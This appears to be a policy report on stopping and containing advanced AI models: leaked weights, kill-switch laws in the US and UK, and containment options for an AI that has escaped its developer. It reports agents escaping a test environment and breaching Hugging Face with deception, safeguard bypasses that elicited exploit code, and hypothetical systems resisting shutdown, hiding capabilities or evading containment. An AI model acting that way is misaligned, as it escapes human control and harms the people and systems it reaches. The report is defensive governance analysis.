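Stolen model weights are also hard to recall, though police or hosting companies may find the copies before they spread if the developer discovers the theft early and few people have the file. But a careful thief will keep quiet, and nobody can prove that no further copy exists. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a reported leak of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shortly before Meta planned to publish it. The report adds that precautions meant for open-weight models are likely to help with leaked closed models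 too, so even a company that never intends to publish its weights has reason to take those precautions.

A leak can also affect models that are still under control. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on another company's hosted model. The company can't repair its filters fast enough to stop the attacks, so it has to withdraw its model.

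Once a model's weights are outside the developer's control, the remaining measures are tracing copies, limiting the computing power available to run them and protecting likely targets. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have methods for inferring which base model a modified version came from, and for watermarking weights in a way that survives some modification. A hosting company can use these methods to detect that a customer is running a dangerous model, but only if it can access the file or query the model.

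Limiting computing power is more promising for very large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that publishing weights does not let everyone use them at scale, because most people cannot afford the specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres. Cloud companies could refuse to run a particular model, or help identify who is running it. These measures would not work against a government or company with its own data centre, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, or the kind of peer-to-peer network now in development.

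Most of the useful precautions come before release. A developer can first give access to a small group and widen it gradually, which gives defenders time to find problems while the model can still be withdrawn. It can also leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. The November 2025 update *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes evidence that this is a more robust way to prevent misuse of open-weight models, but it still calls the protections for such models immature. Researchers are also trying to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen model file would be of little use elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates this technology's readiness as low.

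The following table compares what each action can undo.

| Action | The service | The model's behaviour | Copies others hold | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users or limit the rate | Reduced for some or all customers | Unchanged | Unaffected | Not undone, but new harm may slow |
| Filter answers or remove tools | Continues with fewer functions | Some harmful outputs and actions blocked | Unaffected | Not undone |
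| Roll back | Continues on an older version | Faults from the latest update removed | Unaffected | Not undone; users may already have acted on bad answers |
| Shut down | Ends | Stops on the developer's copies | Unaffected | Not undone; an abrupt stop may add to it |
| Revoke passwords and keys | Agents lose access to accounts | Unchanged | Lose access if they use the same keys | Stolen data stays stolen |
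| Cut the power | Ends, along with other computing on site | Stops until the power returns | Unaffected | Not undone; may add to it |
| Remove the public download | Hosted service unaffected | Unchanged | Existing copies remain; new downloads become harder | Not undone |
| Publish corrected weights | Improves for users who switch | Corrected in the new version only | Remain unless their holders replace them | Not undone |

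Nothing in the last column repairs the harm. The affected people and organisations have to do that, and they may need to restore files, replace passwords or treat patients long after the model has stopped.

### The cost of stopping

A developer may hesitate to shut down a model that customers rely on. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 100,000 payments a day for fraud, and its 50 investigators can each check 40. Without the model, they could check 2,000, or 2 percent. The bank would have to delay the other payments, let them through unchecked, or return to older software. An electricity company that uses a model to forecast demand could also return to its old software, if someone has maintained it. In a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, doctors could go back to reading the full records but would see fewer patients a day.

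O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree in advance with customers who use a model for safety-critical work on a fallback in case the model is restricted. The fallback might be continued access for approved customers, an earlier model, software without AI, or people doing the work by hand. Their contracts should require one, and the developer should contact these customers first when it restricts the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that customers may ignore the requirement or build an inadequate backup, and that for some uses it may be safer not to depend on the model.

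If nobody has tested the fallbacks, the person deciding whether to shut a model down has to compare an uncertain danger from the model with an uncertain number of failures among the customers who use it. The failures are likely to be immediate and publicly linked to the decision, whereas the danger may never materialise. Waiting for more evidence can then look responsible even while the situation is getting worse. The company also has a commercial reason to wait, because it may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it withdraws its model.

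In the past, companies withdrew troublesome models easily. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for anyone to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many other products. They suggest that developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance scheme like those in shipping, with rules to stop companies from benefiting without contributing.

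Customers may not know which AI models their software depends on. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* announced that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be disabled abruptly for everyone, while the company's other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because their software might be using one of the withdrawn models indirectly. A hospital that buys a second product as a backup might find, during the emergency, that it runs on the same model as the first.

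Smaller companies may be especially exposed to a model shutdown. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that they are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large companies can afford a wider range. Using several suppliers helps, but if thousands of companies switch to the same alternative at once, it may not have enough capacity for them.

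A planned outage is the best evidence that a fallback works. A bank could turn the model off for an hour on an ordinary weekday, measure how many payments its staff and older software can handle, and report the result to its regulator and the developer. Longer tests would show whether staff can keep processing payments overnight. The developer would then know, before an emergency, which customers can manage without the model and for how long.

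### Whether a kill switch is feasible

Some critics doubt that a general "kill switch" for AI can exist. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned that a switch could cause disruption and economic harm if someone used it too readily or without clear standards.

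Wilson is right if the aim is to stop all AI. Barnett and colleagues support building emergency shutdown capabilities. They consider it relatively straightforward to stop a system confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

A switch could still be useful if it covered only the most capable models. Guccione argues that a kill switch would set an emergency baseline for the leading developers, though it would not make AI secure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the requirement would initially apply to companies earning at least $500 million from AI and to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This would exclude a phone's photo software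 but include the largest hosted models, whose developers can most easily find and stop the copies.

There is also evidence that people often lack the means to stop AI systems. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the technical capacity in cases of physical harm or involving agents, and the legal authority in cases of other harms, such as fraud and fake images. The percentage is approximate because two language models classified the incidents and the database contains only reported ones. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security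 products and has an interest in the finding, but it had forecast a lower figure of 60 percent.

A partial switch is therefore worth requiring, though it will cover any given level of capability only temporarily. The November 2025 update to the international safety assessment put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a capability that a developer can switch off today may be available within about a year in a model that nobody can recall, so defenders would have about that long to prepare.

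## Government powers and coordination in an AI emergency

A developer that earns its income from a model may be slow to withdraw it, so a government may want to order the withdrawal itself. In June 2026, the US government used an export control law to take two of Anthropic's models out of service. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies, but have had trouble defining which companies, models and events those powers should cover.

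### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That Friday, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter meant Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic believed it could still serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer.

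The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its reasons when it acted, so outsiders had no official account to compare with Anthropic's.

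On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, though not for Fable 5. He withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

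The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that authority.

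Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether the department had the power it used, and another developer could receive a similar directive.

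Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department regularly sends such private letters to companies that export chips to China. It had never before sent one that covered every foreign national in the world. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test. But Just Security adds that, without broader rules on AI safety, one-off private directives may be the issuing department's only option.

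### Reactions abroad

The directive alarmed politicians in countries that had no part in the decision. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Fortune). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Several European politicians called for faster development of European models.

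These reactions are better evidence of political alarm than of practical damage. The models had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models remained available. An equally sudden order against a model in service for a year would be much harder for users to cope with.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that if the United States exercised control unilaterally, it might gain leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. That would also weaken the United States in a later emergency, because an American order works well when the dangerous model belongs to an American company and would reach fewer models if allies had moved to suppliers elsewhere.

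### How well the export power fitted

The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours if the developer cooperates. However, an emergency order needs to control what a technology does, and export law controls only who receives it. If Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans, which the directive allowed as Anthropic described it, an American criminal could have kept using the Amazon technique. The directive also did not prevent American staff from running the models inside the company, but it barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

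Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It objected that a narrow way around one model's safeguards did not justify a recall, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale is based on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It would give officials a better basis for a decision than they had on June 12. But the companies that would receive the orders are writing it, and it does not cover a model that misbehaves unprompted.

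### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that incident. The timing makes this plausible, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of July 13, a week before OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible.

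The bill covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the thresholds could change without another vote in Congress.

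Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its functions or switching an operation to an earlier version. The bill's term for this, a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", closely follows the vocabulary of O'Brien and colleagues.

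The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four events: (1) an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction; (2) it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; (3) it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or (4) it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

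The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident has occurred. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records, tell users as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other examination, and report the incident and the order to Congress.

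A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These provisions sensibly favour speed, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model running during the dispute.

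Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which makes $500 million a year from the technology, but only about 15 percent of the daily revenue of a company that makes $50 billion a year. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. Against a very large company, a court order would probably be more effective than a fine, and the bill allows the department to refer violations to the Attorney General to seek one.

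### Gaps in the bill

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and without this exclusion every successful test could count as a national emergency. But the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

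It is debatable whether the exclusion would have covered the breach. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left their controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the evaluation was still in progress. Congress could settle the question by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

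It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering systems offered to third parties. That is a natural reading of the definition of a covered company, which refers to "such technology" throughout. However, the bill defines the technology only by its computing cost, and the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". On that wording, a company that qualifies because of its public products would also need a way to shut down an expensive internal model. A court could accept either reading, so the bill needs to include unreleased models explicitly.

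That sentence would still leave out a company that has no public products. A well-funded laboratory could spend several hundred million dollars training a model, use it only for its own research and earn nothing from it. Such a model could be more dangerous than any on public sale. A threshold based on computing alone, or on capability, would cover the laboratory. The revenue threshold mainly protects small businesses, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing is rarely small.

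The bill's triggers are also uneven. A model that pursues any unintended goal would be in a "loss-of-control scenario", even if an engineer could correct it in five minutes. Officials could apply that definition to a model that flatters users to win their approval. Yet the June 2026 case would probably not have qualified, because a person had bypassed the safeguards, the model was doing what that person asked, and nobody had reported serious harm. The bill would therefore not give the government a lawful substitute for the order it issued.

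The order also requires an incident that "has occurred". It could still be issued well before any physical harm, because detected concealment would count as an incident. But an official who learned that a model was about to obtain its own weights would have to wait until it succeeded, or find another ground for acting. Elsewhere, the bill asks the department to consider measures that companies would take on evidence of a "credible risk". The same standard would suit the mildest government orders, such as a temporary limit on use.

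The bill does not require companies to practise a shutdown, whereas American nuclear reactor operators have to demonstrate their emergency response in an exercise before they receive a full-power licence. A company would have to maintain the means of shutdown, but the department would be required to check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one. The bill also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Read literally, this provision could cover a shutdown system that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

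Finally, the bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. A company might spend weeks making changes without knowing whether they would satisfy the department, much as Anthropic did in June.

As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wanted the bill passed before the outgoing Congress ended. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

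### The United Kingdom's new clause 12

In the UK, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) proposed letting regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in one. The bill updates the security rules for essential services. The amendment's sponsors were Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, and 11 others, including two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

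The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a network the bill protects has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

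This trigger suits a fast-moving emergency better than the American one, because the minister could act on a reasonable belief about what might happen next. It is also narrower, since a model that behaved oddly or disobeyed instructions would not qualify unless it endangered the country.

New clause 12 also comes much closer than the other proposal to nuclear practice on preparation. The regulations would have to set requirements for equipment that lets a data centre carry out a shutdown order, for secure communication channels for the minister, and for regular emergency exercises to confirm that the operator can receive an order safely and act on it. Operators who did not comply would commit an offence. Before reopening, a data centre would have to go through a review that included reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another.

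Secure channels are important because anyone who could impersonate the minister could turn a safety measure into an attack. A related danger came up when Parliament debated the bill on June 16. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one member said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which might have let someone disable their public transport remotely. A British data centre would need to confirm that an order was genuine and keep its shutdown controls off any network that an intruder or an AI agent could reach.

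New clause 12, like the American bill, is weak on internal models, and perhaps weaker. It applies to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as systems made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A secret prototype would have very few authorised users, so if it escaped from a test and attacked the electricity grid, the minister might have no power under the clause to shut down the prototype or the building it ran in.

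A shutdown order could also do serious harm. According to statements in the same debate, Amazon and Microsoft account for 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market, and many government departments keep most of their systems on the cloud. Closing a large data centre to stop one model might therefore interrupt tax collection or access to hospital records. The clause does not expressly require the minister to weigh that harm against the danger from the model, although ordinary public law would impose some limits. The American bill does require the order to be proportionate.

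The safeguards against misuse are mixed. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate. The High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation, but the clause provides for this only when the government has used its enforcement powers, for example by closing the premises of an operator it suspects of an offence. This gives operators a perverse incentive to disobey, because an operator that obeyed the original shutdown order would have no equivalent right under the clause and would have to rely on general judicial review.

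Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons voted on three amendments on June 16, including new clauses 13 and 14. New clause 13, which would have required a strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255. The bill then moved to the House of Lords, where members had tabled a long list of amendments by August 26.

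Shutdown powers came up again in the Lords, where proposals would let ministers deactivate powerful AI systems and switch off data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem*. This suggests that the Commons had not added such a power. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but argued that the country also needs to control more of its own technology. Civo would benefit from that, though his argument is reasonable, since a British minister could close a British data centre but not an American one serving British users.

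The following table compares the June directive with the two proposals.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Anthropic | Large commercial AI companies | Mainly data centre operators |
| Grounds for an order | National security, under export law | A defined incident that has already occurred | Reasonable belief that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
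| Preparation required | None | Technical means to suspend or shut down a model | Equipment, secure channels and regular exercises |
| Unreleased models | Covered only as to foreign access | Unclear | Apparently outside the definition |
| Later review | Lawsuit, withdrawn before a ruling | Department, then a federal appeals court | Parliament; High Court for enforcement action |
| End of the order | When the department chose | No fixed date | Data centre must report and correct the fault first |

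### Whether existing emergency law is enough

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, allows the government to make regulations when a serious emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They lapse after at most 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use them to close a data centre in a national AI emergency.

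But officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, show that existing powers were inadequate, and then contact an operator that might never have considered how to carry out the order. If the operator had not already installed a separate control line and rehearsed with its night shift, emergency regulations could not make up for that. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also contains powers to give directions for national security. New clause 12 would add a more specific power, but its duties to prepare are the most useful part.

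Another amendment debated on June 16 would have improved coordination at less risk. When a reported cyber incident materially involved a machine-learning system, the national incident response team would have had to share the technical details within 72 hours with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. That deadline is too slow for an attack still under way, but the amendment would have helped the government's AI specialists learn from incidents otherwise reported only to its cybersecurity staff.

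### Objections to emergency powers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face timeline supports him, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a federal order would have come too late to stop it. A federal power would be more useful against a danger that lasted for days, or against a company that had noticed the problem and refused to stop.

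Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety", meeting them and doing no more. BP's emergency plan for the Gulf of Mexico shows that this has happened before. But this concern is a stronger argument against paper requirements than against the power itself. A company cannot satisfy an unannounced exercise by filing a document, and a regulator could raise the standard whenever an exercise revealed a weakness.

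The risk of misuse is harder to address. A minister could cite a vague danger to act against a company that had criticised the government, then withhold the evidence on national security grounds. Suspicion about the June directive spread quickly because outsiders could not compare Anthropic's treatment with a published rule. Under the Kill Switch Act, disclosure laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets and security details but make abuse harder for the public to detect, so the required report to Congress is an important safeguard.

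Objective triggers for emergency powers would leave less room for misuse, but officials can count deaths and financial losses only after the harm occurs. A phrase such as "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" applies earlier but gives officials wide discretion. Triggers based on whether a model has got past the developer's barriers, for example by leaving its test environment, would be a better compromise because investigators can check them against technical records before anyone is hurt.

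An emergency order should be no broader than the danger, and a more disruptive order should require stronger evidence. The American bill already lists most of the steps between suspending one customer and shutting a model down for everyone, which makes its powers easier to defend than a single power to shut the model down completely.

Orders should also expire unless the government renews them, so that a hurried decision doesn't become permanent because nobody reviewed it. Letting an order expire before the model is repaired can be dangerous, so the law might let an initial order last about a week and require written evidence for each extension. A government that really is facing an uncontrolled AI system will have little difficulty producing that evidence. The company would then know what it had to fix, and a court would have something specific to review.

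### When an emergency crosses borders

American and British proposals give officials authority over companies and buildings at home, but a single AI model can affect people in many countries. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating foreign developers. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask any developer with a general-purpose model on the EU market to restrict, withdraw or recall it, wherever the developer is based. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

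The Commission's procedure relies largely on information requests, evaluations and discussions with the developer. This suits a model that has proved unsafe over several weeks, but the procedure would be difficult to complete during an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

China's Emergency Response Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades of severity. Local governments generally respond first, and higher authorities take over as an incident grows or spreads across boundaries. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, also lists AI security as a concern. This system has the advantage that officials already know the chain of command. But the response starts where the harm occurs, which works less well for an AI model that could be running in another province or country than it does for a flood.

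In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel can help if each side staffs it at all hours and they have agreed what to report. An American official could use it to warn that a cyberattack came from a malfunctioning commercial model and not from the American military, which might prevent retaliation. The channel would give neither government authority over the other's companies. Both governments would be reluctant to disclose that one of their strongest models had escaped, because the warning would reveal what the model could do and how its developer had failed to contain it.

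Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial precedent for warning other countries about an AI emergency. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within months, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to notify other countries that could be affected by a release, and to provide details such as the time and location of the accident. A similar notice for an AI emergency would have to identify the model, the computers it was using and the signs that other countries should look for, and they would need it within minutes.

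### A developer, a data centre and victims in three countries

Suppose an American company runs a model in a British data centre, and agents built on that model start disrupting hospital computers in Poland. The Polish authorities have the strongest reason to act but the least control over the source. They can disconnect the hospitals, move patients, block hostile network traffic and ask the European Commission for help, but they cannot enter the data centre or order the company's engineers to stop the model.

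The building is within British jurisdiction, but under new clause 12 the minister would need evidence that a network covered by the bill had been compromised. Damage confined to Polish hospitals would probably not be enough. Britain might still persuade the operator to act voluntarily, or use another national security power, but officials would be arguing about their authority while the attack continued.

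The American government would be in the best position to stop the model, because its order would go to the company that controls every hosted copy. The Kill Switch Act does not say that the deaths or economic damage must occur in the United States, so harm in Poland could be grounds for an order. But the Act requires consultation only with American officials. They would have to decide whether to trust Polish evidence and might, without consulting other countries, shut down a service their hospitals depended on.

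The three governments could settle most of this in advance. Poland would send its evidence to a duty officer in Washington, using a contact and an authentication method that both sides had already tested. The United States would order the developer to stop the agents, and if necessary the model. Britain would prepare to isolate the affected servers in case the developer did not respond or had lost control of its own systems. Each country would also need a law that allowed it to act even if the only serious harm was to people abroad.

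Such an agreement would be most likely to fail if the developer's own government wanted the model to keep running, perhaps because its armed forces were using it. Poland could protest diplomatically, but that might take too long to help the hospitals. The British government would then be the only one both willing and physically able to cut the model off. Countries that host large data centres therefore have good reason to give themselves that power, even if they have no leading AI developer.

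## Containing and recovering from an AI system that has spread beyond its developer

An emergency order to a developer or data centre can stop a model running on its computers. If copies are also running elsewhere, responders have to cut them off from whatever they need to operate, remove them, and then repair the damage, including damage caused by the response.

No AI system is confirmed to have spread in this way. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but it treats full escape as hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. It is therefore worth planning for full escape, although such plans rest mostly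 on reasoning and on experience with other hazards.

### Accidental and adversarial incidents

Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents by cause into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it, and accidental ones, in which no system does. For example, thousands of trading agents might react to each other so fast that they drain a market of cash before anyone can intervene. Gradual loss of control through dependence on AI also counts as accidental.

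For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and reactors shut down automatically on the same principle. Breaking the connection is often enough because nothing is trying to restore it.

Adversarial incidents call for escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures, with more senior approval at each step. They keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher takes this structure from Cold War nuclear strategy. He thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation needs a legal framework at the level of national security.

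Responders would have to know which kind of incident they were facing, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would tell. The Hugging Face intrusion had features of both kinds, because the agents used deception but apparently only to do well on a test.

Responders who mistake an accident for an attack prolong the outage unnecessarily, but mistaking an attack for an accident is more dangerous because the circuit breaker then resets and reconnects the hostile system. It would be safer to automate only the disconnection and have a person approve the reconnection, at least until investigators know the cause.

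### The three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher lists five things that containment can take away from an AI system: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and the power supply. They are ordered roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do to everyone else. He believes a system would need all five to operate worldwide, but could survive in one region with fewer.

Gruetzemacher then groups the measures into three classes by severity. The last column of the table shows where the system would have to be running for each class to work. He states this assumption outright only for Class 1, and the assumptions for the other two follow from his descriptions.

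| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident | Where the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval of important steps | In a single data centre, or wherever the developer can stop it without outside help |
| 1 | Closing groups of data centres, dividing or shutting down networks | Regulators' emergency shutdowns, national network separation, limits on computing | On infrastructure that the authorities can find and control |
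| 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Possibly anywhere, but still dependent on power and industry that people can switch off |

The assumption behind Class 1 is the most doubtful. A sophisticated system might have moved to home computers or small businesses' servers, which no official has a list of. Fairly simple agents on a million household devices could be harder to remove than a far more capable system still in one building.

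Gruetzemacher also expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. A system that spreads beyond one data centre will probably not stop at two or three. Officials who plan to escalate gradually may therefore find few useful steps between closing one building and disrupting a national network.

Class 2 could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where people are about to lose all control, and he wants very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He generally advises against automatic triggers for it because of the danger of false alarms. He also admits that strong evidence may not arrive quickly, so officials might use Class 2 too late.

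He proposes that officials use a class of containment once the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the containment would do. If closing a country's data centres for a week would cost $20 billion, an incident would have to do about $20 billion of damage to justify it. This is a reasonable test of proportion, but it works badly if officials count only the damage so far. An incident that has cost $1 billion and is doubling every day will pass $20 billion in less than five days. Officials should compare the damage containment would do with the damage they expect if they wait, even though the estimate will be uncertain.

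### RAND's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options for countering a system that has already spread around the world: using another AI against it, shutting down the internet, and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. Vermeer chose these because they might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly on its own. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

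Vermeer assumes officials have already established that the danger is imminent and catastrophic, which might be the hardest part in practice. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's study and draws on it, so the two works are not independent.

Vermeer considers two designs for a countering AI. One, "digital vermin", would be programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. These programs would have to adapt faster than the rogue system could remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first.

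A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. Its main advantage would be computing power, since it could use entire data centres while the rogue system would have to steal what it used.

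Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But both are only concepts, and either could become a second system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher would use them after containment, because they do not quickly cut off the power or networks that the rogue system depends on.

The aim of **an internet shutdown** would be to stop the system from copying itself further and to keep existing copies from coordinating, but it would not delete any of them. Vermeer describes three places to intervene: the routes between networks, the directory of internet names, and the physical connections.

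Large network operators constantly tell each other which routes lead to which addresses. If all the biggest ones withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To force this, the American government would need control of nearly all these companies, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI system might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

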